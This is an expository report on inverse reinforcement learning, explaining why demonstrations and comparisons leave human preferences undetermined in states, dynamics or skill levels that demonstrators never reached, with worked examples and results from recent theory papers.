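# Inferring human preferences in situations no human demonstrator ever reached

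## The problem and the terms it needs

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want from what they do, say or choose, so that a machine can act accordingly. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down in full, as in driving, household robotics or answering open-ended questions. The evidence always comes from situations that people have been in or have judged, but a capable machine may reach situations that nobody has experienced or judged.

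Suppose some amateur drivers steer a small delivery robot by remote control around a park where they see only grass and dirt. They keep to the dirt where they can, cut across the grass when the detour would be long, and stop at a steep bank because none of them can get the robot up it. From the recordings, a learning program infers a penalty of about 1 per metre for dirt and 3 per metre for grass. The robot then practises in simulation until it can climb the bank, and on the far side it meets a bed of moss. It can cross 5 metres of moss or go round on 20 metres of dirt, so it should cross if the penalty for moss is less than 4 per metre and go round if it is more. The penalty is perhaps 3 for a driver who thinks of moss as a kind of grass, but it may be 40 for one who thinks of it as something fragile that took decades to grow. The recordings fit both drivers equally well, because nobody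 in them had the option of driving on moss.

The example adapts one from *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in which an engineer writes the scoring rule herself, with grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later meets lava. Its terrain classifier gives the lava a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary score, so the robot may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a rule penalising lava would have led to the same behaviour in every lava-free place the engineer had considered, and they built a cautious planner on that observation. Lava makes the failure vivid, but most of the difficulty lies in cases like moss, where, unlike with lava, the right answer isn't obvious.

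When an agent enters a situation that the human data do not cover, which preferences should it act on, and on what grounds? The grounds matter as much as the choice. A robot that drives round the moss by luck may have done what the drivers would have wanted, but the same procedure gives no assurance that it will do so on the next unfamiliar surface.

### States, policies and support

Researchers usually state the problem in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the standard version. An MDP has a set of states (for the robot, its position, speed and the ground beneath it) and a set of actions (steer, accelerate, brake). Its transition dynamics, $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and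 action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for each step, and here it represents what the person wants. The penalties in the park are negative rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

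$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. A policy's suboptimality is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value, both measured under the true reward.

Each policy also has a visitation distribution, which is the discounted share of time that an agent following it spends on each state-action pair:

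$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

The value is then a weighted sum of rewards, $V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)R(s,a)$, and any pair with $d^{\pi}(s,a)=0$ contributes nothing to it. The reward assigned to moss therefore does not affect the drivers' value, but it changes the robot's as soon as its policy reaches moss.

The support of a policy is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that it visits with non-zero probability. A dataset also has a support, which is usually smaller. For example, a driver who takes the footbridge once a year may well not take it during the week of recording. An off-support state is any state outside the support of the human data.

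### Learning a reward from people

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions that a person produced while doing a task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a set of demonstrations and an MDP whose reward function is missing, and searches for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead derives behaviour from a given reward function. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging on to a crowded freeway. The car's software can use recorded trajectories of earlier drivers on the ramp to estimate how a typical driver trades speed against safety.

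Most IRL methods work in a loop. The program starts with a candidate reward function, computes the behaviour that would be optimal under it, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward function, repeating these steps until the difference is small. Many methods keep the search manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of given features, $R(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a)$, so that the program only has to find the weights. A feature might be the slope or the presence of grass.

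In this report, an amateur demonstrator is a person whose skill limits both which states they reach and how well they act in them. A common way to model demonstrators' mistakes is to treat them as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ is a rationality parameter. The person picks at random when $\beta=0$ and almost always picks the best action when $\beta$ is large.

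People can also judge results that they could not have produced. A reward model is a network that engineers train on such judgements, so that it predicts how people would score or rank outputs. The evidence is typically a pile of pairwise comparisons, and the usual formula linking comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

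$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with $\beta=1$. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 73%; with a gap of two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. If every surface had its own separate score, comparisons could fix the score of moss relative to dirt only through a chain linking the two, such as moss against grass and grass against dirt. Without such a chain, more data on grass and dirt would not help. A neural network will still output a number for moss, because it computes all its scores with the same parameters. That number reflects how the network generalises rather than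 anyone's opinion of moss.

### New states, changed dynamics, greater skill

Three changes can separate an agent from the people it learned from, and it is easy to run them together.

The agent may reach *new states*. For example, someone might move the robot, with the same wheels and software, to a different park that has moss. Formally, the support of the robot's policy is no longer contained in the support of the human data. The reward in the new states is unknown.

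The *dynamics* may change instead. If a mechanic fits different tyres, the same steering command on the same dirt path has a different effect. The drivers' preferences about the path presumably haven't changed, but their recorded actions may now be wrong.

The agent's *skill* may also exceed the human's while everything else stays the same. For example, the robot might find a way to cover the familiar paths in half the time, with the old tyres and in the old park. Then $V^{\pi_{\text{robot}}}>V^{\pi_{\text{human}}}$ under the true reward, which can happen even if the robot never leaves ground that the drivers knew. A program that assumes the drivers were optimal can misread their data. If they took corners wide because they could not steer tightly, it will conclude that people like wide corners.

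In practice, one change often causes another. The robot in the park reached the moss because it had learned to climb, but better tyres might also have got it there. The three changes are still worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Replanning with the same reward can handle the new tyres, and a better model of human error can handle the wide corners, but neither gives the robot a penalty for moss.

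### Copying actions and learning a reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, uses no reward. It treats states as inputs and actions as labels, and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ over the recorded pairs. A state with no recorded action contributes no term to this sum. If the policy is a lookup table, the entry for moss keeps its initial value. If it is a neural network, it will output some steering command for moss, perhaps the one that suited the most similar thing in the recordings, but training never tested that command.

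The robot can go wrong well before it reaches the moss. A small steering error puts it slightly off the drivers' usual line, where recordings are sparser and the next error tends to be larger. Lecture slides by Martin, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this drift among the weaknesses of cloning, along with poor generalisation to unseen data. A standard remedy is to ask a person for the right action in the states the robot has drifted into, which works as long as the person knows it.

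A reward function seemed to offer a way to handle situations no demonstrator had reached. A recorded action is tied to one situation and one set of dynamics, whereas a reward is supposed to capture the reason for the action, which an agent can use to compute new actions. Arora and Doshi give the usual argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function remains as good as it was. They write that the learned reward "simply needs to be extended" to new states.

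How easily a new state can be scored depends on its features. Suppose the drivers met flat dirt, flat grass and steep grass. Steep dirt is a new state, but the recordings contain evidence about slope and about dirt, so adding the two weights gives a reasonable score, provided that people's preferences are additive. A state with moss can't be scored this way, because the moss feature was zero in every recording and any weight on it fits the data equally well.

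A score for moss therefore has to be based on something else, and one real robot used touch. *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (2023), by Karnan and colleagues, presents PATERN, a method for off-road navigation over ground that looks unfamiliar. A human operator first ranks all the known terrains. According to the thesis *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), the system pairs images of the ground with two-second histories of the robot's motion, its joint angles and how far its feet sink in. It learns a space in which it can measure how alike two surfaces feel, then uses a new surface's nearest neighbours in that space to place it in the operator's preferences.

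In physical trials, Karnan and colleagues found that the method matched the operator's preferences and coped with new terrain and lighting. It assumes that the operator's preferences follow how the ground feels underfoot, which is plausible for mud and gravel. But moss may feel much like lawn, and joint sensors can't measure a person's reason for wanting the moss left alone. The robot also needs readings from a surface before it can make the comparison, so the method is poorly suited to surfaces that would damage the robot, such as lava.

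### Where the problem came from, and why it is now practical

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He partly wanted to build computational models of human and animal behaviour and, by Arora and Doshi's account, already argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Two of them assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy, and a third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the paper's argument for the approach, that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

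The same paper contains the main reason for doubt, which is that many different reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. This gives the program a definite answer, but sharp separation is not evidence that the demonstrator has those preferences, especially in situations the demonstrator never reached.

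For a long time this mattered little in practice, because the demonstrator was usually more capable than the learner. Arora and Doshi describe one of the best-known early applications, in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

In some fields, models now help reach results before any human has demonstrated them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib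 communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), who adds that the checks do not explain the argument. An expert guided the work for months, but no mathematician had demonstrated a proof of the hypothesis for a model to learn from.

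The contest is closer in forecasting. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is right, and events can settle whether a forecast was right, without relying on human skill. Nothing comparable can settle whether the robot took the right route on the moss. Nobody has a formal statement of what the drivers would want beyond the bank, so a computer can't check the route against one. One test of a learned reward that Arora and Doshi describe is to hold back some of the demonstrations and see how well the resulting policy predicts them. This tests the reward only in places where the drivers went.

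## What demonstrations leave undetermined about unvisited states

The drivers in the park could not reach the moss, so their recordings could not contain evidence about it. Recordings can be almost as uninformative about an option that people could have taken at any time.

### The branch nobody takes

Suppose a walker comes to a fork with three branches, worth 1, 2 and $x$ to her. A learning program has the first two values from other evidence, but it doesn't have $x$. It records her at the fork 20 times, and she never takes the third branch.

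If the demonstrator is optimal and takes the branch worth 2 every time, the recordings show only that the value of the other branch, $x$, is at most 2. They would be the same whether $x$ were 1.9 or minus a million.

A Boltzmann-rational walker gives away a little more, because she sometimes picks a worse option by mistake. With $\beta=1$, the chance that she avoids the third branch on all 20 occasions is

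$$\left(\frac{e^{1}+e^{2}}{e^{1}+e^{2}+e^{x}}\right)^{20}$$

| Value of the third branch, $x$ | Probability of 20 avoidances |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 0.15 |
| −2 | 0.77 |
| −5 | 0.99 |
| −50 | 1.00 |

The recordings are strong evidence against $x=2$ and weaker evidence against $x=0$. They barely distinguish $x=-5$ from $x=-50$, because a sensible walker would avoid the third branch whether it was muddy or mined, so both values predict the recorded choices almost perfectly.

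Further observation helps, but very slowly. To favour −50 over −5 by 20 to 1, the program would need to see about 4,500 visits to the fork without a single use of the third branch. Favouring −50 over −10 by the same margin would take about 670,000. The chance of a mistaken choice shrinks exponentially as the option gets worse, and once the mistake is too rare to turn up, making the option worse still changes nothing that anyone could record. (All of this assumes that she could have taken the third branch. If she couldn't, she would avoid it whatever $x$ was, which is a problem for the next section.)

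An agent that always faces the same three branches doesn't need to know $x$, but it needs to know $x$ when a fallen tree blocks two of them.

### All the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell dealt with this kind of ambiguity by picking one of the many reward functions that fit. More recent theoretical work keeps the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. At the fork, this set includes every $x$ up to 2.

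Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask how much of this set a program can recover from a fixed batch of recordings, when it can neither explore nor put questions to the demonstrator. They start from a definition that Metelli and colleagues had proposed in 2021. Under it, a reward is feasible if the expert's action is the best one in every state, including states that the expert never enters:

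$$Q^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s))\;\ge\;Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, which always picks the same action in the same state. Applying the definition requires knowing what the expert would do in every state. That requirement is reasonable if a program can place the expert in any state and observe what the expert does. A program with only a fixed set of recordings cannot determine what the drivers would do on moss.

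Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask for less. In their definition a reward is feasible if the expert's policy earns as much as any policy could from the usual starting point:

$$\mathcal{R}=\left\{R \;:\; V^{\pi_E}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(s_0)\right\}$$

with both values computed under $R$. (Their tasks have a fixed number of steps and no discounting.) The expert's actions now have to be best only in the states that the expert visits. Every reward that met the old definition meets the new one, and many more do as well. For an agent that will start where the expert started and do the same job in the same surroundings, this costs little, because its behaviour in places it never enters makes no difference.

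The new definition makes explicit how little an agent can learn from the demonstrations if it will go further than the expert. Rewards outside the expert's support can take almost any value, as long as they do not make it worthwhile for the expert to leave. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that even this limit is loose, because a bad step on the way out can offset something good further on. Suppose the third branch has a gate, worth $g$, and a meadow behind it, worth $m$. If an optimal walker never goes that way, we can infer only that $g+m\le 2$. The meadow could be worth 100 if the gate is worth $-98$ or less. For an agent that reaches the meadow without using the gate, the demonstrations set no upper or lower limit on $m$.

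### When nobody knows where an action leads

Most datasets don't contain enough information to determine even the more modest set. Deciding whether a reward is feasible requires comparing the expert's policy with the alternatives, which requires knowing where those alternatives lead.

Suppose a candidate reward gives 5 points for reaching a pond and nothing for anything else. The expert always turns left at a certain junction and never reaches the pond. If a right turn leads to the pond, the expert has been passing up 5 points, so the reward isn't feasible. If a right turn leads to a dead end and the pond can't be reached at all, the reward is feasible. Recordings of the expert turning left can't show where the right turn leads, however many there are.

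Lazzati and colleagues give their learner a second dataset to help with this. It comes from a "behavioural policy" that may wander more widely than the expert and need not be good at anything. Together the two datasets reveal the transition dynamics for every state-action pair that somebody tried often enough. For the remaining pairs, any dynamics at all fit the data, even if the recordings are unlimited. They prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set under such partial coverage, and they put two learnable sets around it instead:

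$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{T'}\mathcal{R}_{T'}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{T'}\mathcal{R}_{T'}$$

$T'$ ranges over all dynamics consistent with the data, and $\mathcal{R}_{T'}$ is the feasible set that would result if $T'$ were true. The sub-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ contains the rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the untried actions do. The super-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one $T'$. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable set bounds it more tightly from either side. The pond reward is in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set.

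The basic algorithm, IRLO, estimates the expert's policy and the dynamics from the recordings, then computes the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets as if those estimates were exact. It needs few expert trajectories, only enough to see each state on the expert's routes at least once, but greater accuracy requires more data in the second dataset. With limited data, IRLO can wrongly include a reward in the sub-feasible set or wrongly exclude one from the super-feasible set.

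PIRLO, the pessimistic version, guards against both errors. It builds a confidence set around the estimated dynamics, a range that very probably includes the true dynamics. It admits a reward to the sub-feasible set only if the lowest value the expert's action could have within that range is at least as high as the highest value any alternative could have. It excludes a reward from the super-feasible set only if the expert's action falls short even under the assumptions most favorable to that action. With high probability, the estimated sub-feasible set then lies inside the true feasible set, and the estimated super-feasible set contains it. An algorithm could meet that guarantee trivially by returning the empty set and the set of all rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues also prove that PIRLO's sets converge to the correct ones as data accumulate. PIRLO needs more data than IRLO, and the extra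 amount can grow with the sixth power of the length of the task.

Lazzati and colleagues sort all reward functions into feasible, infeasible and undecided. They suggest using this classification as a sanity check on rewards from other inverse reinforcement learning methods, and they tried it on highway driving data.

In PIRLO, "feasible" means only that a reward would explain the demonstrations, and rewards that explain them equally well can disagree about everything else. At the fork, $x=-2$ and $x=-50$ are both certainly feasible. In the park, penalties of 3 and 40 for moss are also certainly feasible, given plenty of data on how the robot moves, including failed attempts on the bank. More recordings will shrink the undecided class, but the disagreement that matters for the robot is among the feasible rewards.

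### How expert data alone lead back to copying

Many projects have only the expert's recordings and no second dataset. Lazzati and colleagues prove a discouraging result for that case, which they present under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If the expert is deterministic, every reward in the sub-feasible set satisfies

$$R(s,\pi_E(s))\;\ge\;R(s,a)$$

for every state $s$ that the expert visits and every action $a$. In other words, a reward that certainly explains the demonstrations can never give another action a higher immediate score than the one the expert took.

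Nobody has tried action $a$ in state $s$, so as far as the demonstrations show, $a$ could lead to exactly the same place as the expert's action. If it did, and also earned a higher immediate reward, the expert would have made a mistake. A reward function that gives $a$ the higher immediate reward is therefore not certain to make the expert optimal.

When the drivers in the park cut across grass to avoid a long detour, they gave up the better immediate score of dirt for a shorter route. The inequality rules out any such trade, so the drivers' actual reward is not in the sub-feasible set, even though by assumption it explains their behaviour perfectly.

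The rewards that remain in the set behave much like a list of the expert's actions. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will do what the expert did in states the expert visited, but it has no guidance elsewhere. One reward that always qualifies gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, which is equivalent to behavioural cloning. IRL was meant to recover the reasons for the expert's actions, and an approach limited to what expert data makes certain has to give up most of that aim.

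Data on where other actions lead remove the restriction. If the program knows that another action leads somewhere different from the expert's, then at least one surely feasible reward scores that action above the expert's. The robot could collect such data without human judgement by driving at random. The data would let a program recognise that the drivers accepted grass for a shorter route, but would not determine the penalty for moss.

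### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

A yes-or-no test of feasibility also treats near misses and absurdities alike. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace it with a measure of how badly a reward fits, which is the expert's suboptimality under that reward:

$$\overline{C}(R)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi_E}(s_0)$$

In one example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or soup, and eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither is feasible, since both rank the cake above the muffin, but the muffin's reward is 0.01 below the cake's in the first and 1 below it in the second.

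The graded measure also scales to large state spaces. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set may require at least one observation of the expert per state, even when rewards and dynamics are linear in a few known features. In their proof, the expert chooses between two actions in each of $S$ states, and the reward consists of a single weight on the first action. If the expert takes that action in every state, the weight could be anything from 0 to 1, but if the expert takes the other action in just one state, the weight must be exactly 0. A program therefore has to check every state to rule out an exception. Under the graded measure, with all states equally likely, that exception would add at most $1/S$ to the misfit, so the program can ignore it. When the program can explore freely, the amount of data it needs under this measure depends on the number of features rather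 than the number of states.

The method can also use demonstrations from amateurs if someone can specify in advance a range for how suboptimal they are. For each candidate reward, the program measures how far the demonstrator's suboptimality under that reward falls outside the range.

None of this gives new information about the options that people passed over. Swapping the scores of cake and soup in the first candidate leaves the misfit at 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues regard this as correct, because a person who eats a muffin has revealed nothing about how cake compares with soup. If the walker at the fork always takes the branch worth 2, setting $x=2.1$ gives a misfit of 0.1, while $x=-2$ and $x=-50$ both give 0. Demonstrations can therefore count against a high value for an avoided option, but on this measure they never count against a low one.

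Lazzati and colleagues prove that the misfit cannot be learned from a fixed dataset when some actions are untried, because it depends on the best achievable value, which depends on where those actions lead. They instead report a best and a worst case, which would be 0 and 5 for the pond reward.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Demonstrations leave the learned reward partly undetermined in states that demonstrators visited regularly, as well as in those they avoided. The ambiguity in the visited states is harmless until the agent uses the reward in a different environment.

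The best-known form is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and 0 to states where the task ends. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The reward now depends on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$. For example, the agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on entering $s_1$ and loses $\Phi(s_1)$ one step later, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every trajectory from the same start, so it doesn't change how policies compare. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

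Demonstrations leave rewards undetermined in a second way, because only the average reward of an action affects behaviour. If an action leads to one of two places at random, raising the reward for arriving at one and lowering it for the other doesn't change how anyone acts, as long as the average stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several kinds of data, how much the reward can change without changing the data. The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution among next states. In the environment where the data came from, all the rewards that fit the policy rank policies in the same order, so an agent can use any of them there.

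Recorded trajectories give almost as much, because a Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries everything they can reach. With unlimited visits to the fork, we could eventually detect even $x=-50$. But Skalse and colleagues prove that the trajectories don't constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions at all, and for people who can't climb the bank, that includes every transition on the moss.

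Comparisons can in principle determine more than demonstrations. If people compare short clips that may start in any state, unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise determine the reward of every physically possible transition, including those no demonstrator could reach. For example, a person who can't climb the bank could still compare two clips of a robot on moss. The theorem assumes that the person has a settled opinion about the clips.

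### Taking a learned reward to another environment

Skalse and colleagues remark, without proving it, that no guarantee is possible when a learned reward is transferred to an environment whose reachable states are very different from those of the old one. They say the learned reward will then "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to return one reward that fits the demonstrations rather than another, such as a preference for small weights or the architecture of a neural network.

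Their theorem concerns a milder change, in which the states stay the same and only the dynamics differ. The true reward, the old dynamics and the new dynamics can be anything, and any number can be assigned to each state-action pair where the dynamics differ. For every such assignment, some reward function has all the same effects on behaviour as the true reward under the old dynamics, while its expected rewards at those pairs under the new dynamics are exactly the assigned numbers.

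*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 3 points for a move straight right, −3 for a move straight left and 0 for everything else. A second reward gives −3 for straight right, 3 for straight left, 3 for either diagonal move to the right and −3 for either diagonal move to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so demonstrations there cannot reveal which one the agent is optimizing. If the grid stops being slippery and the agent always moves where it intends, it should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

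Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the dynamics can do large damage. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the rewards rank policies. For any change in the dynamics, even a slight one at a single state, the rewards that fit the old data include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the true reward is.

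They prove the same for the discount factor. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Potential shaping can add $\gamma_1 X$ to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it, which cancels out for a demonstrator with discount factor $\gamma_1$. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma_2$, the route through the stop gains $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$. With factors of 0.95 and 0.90 and $X=1000$, the agent gets a bonus of 50 that does not exist for the demonstrator, and $X$ can be arbitrarily large.

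These results qualify the previous section's claim that the robot can handle new tyres by replanning with the same reward. That works if the robot has the drivers' true reward, but replanning might go badly wrong with a learned reward that merely fits their driving on the old tyres.

### Whether assumptions can rescue the transfer

All of these theorems assume finitely many states, unlimited data, and demonstrators who behave exactly as the learner's model of them predicts. Real data are limited and real people don't fit the model exactly, so relaxing these assumptions would generally make preferences harder to infer. Dropping other assumptions might make this easier.

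The result about changed dynamics depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the learner considers only rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, as in the simple MDP of the previous section, it can no longer shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action, and Skalse and Abate's theorem does not apply. This restriction solves only part of the problem, because potential shaping is still possible in the form $R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$, where the expectation uses the old dynamics. Under new dynamics, the added terms no longer cancel. They leave a remainder of $\gamma$ times the difference between the old and new averages of $\Phi$, which can outweigh everything else if $\Phi$ is large enough. Skalse and Abate mention a stricter class in which each reward attaches to a single transition and no two rewards differ by shaping, but few human goals fit that description.

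Choosing a better inductive bias does not by itself restore the guarantee, as Skalse and Abate prove. If two people with different rewards produce the same data, the learner must return the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them where they disagree about what to do. Assuming something about the true reward does not help either if the learner still chooses from all possible rewards, because every true reward has rivals that fit the data equally well and transfer badly.

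Suppose the true reward belongs to some restricted class with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner picks only from that class, and no two rewards in the class fit the same data but conflict in the new environment. Then the learner will go wrong with probability at most $\delta$. Simple rewards are one candidate for such a class. In the slippery grid, a learner that prefers simple rewards would probably choose the one that favors moving right, because the other implies that someone enjoys diagonals and dislikes straight lines.

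The transfer theorems show that a guarantee is missing, but many of the rival rewards they rely on are contrived enough for a sensible prior to dismiss, which seems a fair reason not to panic. This argument is much weaker for new states. A penalty of 3 per metre for moss is as simple as a penalty of 40, and one could easily meet a driver with either. If we only considered rewards that penalise natural surfaces by at most 3 per metre, the robot would cross the moss, which would be right for the first driver and wrong for the second. The recordings cannot show whether the true reward is among those considered.

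At the fork, the agent's choice can depend on its prior. A fallen tree has blocked the two familiar branches, and an agent acting for the walker can take the third branch or go home. Going home is worth −4. Suppose the agent believes the third branch is worth either −2 or −50. If it initially gave −50 a probability of 1%, the 20 avoidances raise that to 1.3%, the branch has an expected value of about −2.6, and the agent takes it. If it started at 10%, the same avoidances raise that to 12.7%, the expected value is about −8.1, and the agent goes home.

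## Separating what amateurs wanted from what they were able to do

The calculations at the fork assumed that the walker could have taken the third branch whenever she liked. If the branch instead starts with a high stile and she has a bad knee, she will stay off it whether it is worth 100 or −100, so the same 20 visits are compatible with any $x$.

### Four reasons for an absence

People may never have entered a state because they did not want to, could not, did not know of it, or never had the occasion. Only the first reason is evidence of what the state is worth. If bushes hide the third branch, the walker's choices do not depend on $x$. If she has heard that the branch is boggy, her choices reflect what she believes it is worth, so they are evidence about $x$ only as far as the rumour is accurate. If the park keeper closed the branch during the week of recording, she could not choose whether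 to take it.

A recording of someone going elsewhere does not show which reason applies. Suppose the program gives a probability $q$ to the possibility that the branch was never a live option for her, and that this has nothing to do with $x$. The probability of $n$ avoidances is then

$$q+(1-q)\left(\frac{e^{1}+e^{2}}{e^{1}+e^{2}+e^{x}}\right)^{n}$$

This never falls below $q$, however good the branch is, so the avoidances cannot favour a bad branch over a good one by more than $1/q$ to 1. With $q=0$, 20 avoidances favour $x=-5$ over $x=2$ by about 58,000 to 1. With $q$ at 1% the ratio drops to 99 to 1, and at 50% it is 2 to 1 and further visits would barely raise it. $q$ is practically 1 for the amateur drivers and the far side of the bank.

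Failed attempts are a little more informative. A driver who drives at the bank six times presumably wanted to get up it, perhaps as a short cut. But she didn't know about the moss, so her attempts don't show what she thinks of it.

Demonstrators can also learn while they are being recorded. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates demonstrators who do this. In its simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which gives an apple or a banana. If each action is equally likely to give either fruit, the choices of someone who already knows this don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner tends to repeat an action that gave the preferred fruit and to switch after getting the other, so the changes in behaviour reveal the preference. At the fork, a walker who tries the third branch once and never goes back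 provides better evidence about $x$ than one who has never looked down it.

The inference program has to account for the demonstrators' learning, though. Giles and Chan tested one that treated learners as if their habits were settled, using a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards. After 181 trajectories, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Programs that assumed some kind of learning did well in most cases, even with the wrong learning parameters.

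### Why behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Even if a program knew what the drivers would do in every state, including those with moss, it still couldn't work out what they want. Behaviour depends on both people's goals and how well they pursue them, as with the drivers' wide corners.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) turned this into a theorem. The paper describes a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ makes $(p,R)$ compatible with $\pi$. This is true because a planner that outputs $\pi$ for every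 reward function always satisfies the definition.

The observed policy therefore rules out no reward function. Watching people who act optimally in enough different environments would resolve most of the ambiguities of the previous section, but not this one. Mindermann and Armstrong add, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the agent then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

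Theorems like this usually lose their force once the learner prefers simple explanations, and the surprising part of the paper is that here the preference doesn't help. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Three absurd pairs do very well by this measure:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
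| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |

In a compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function outputs $\pi$, so the pair can't be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines to a description of $\pi$ and is therefore close to the minimum complexity. The middle row is behavioural cloning again, written as a reward function.

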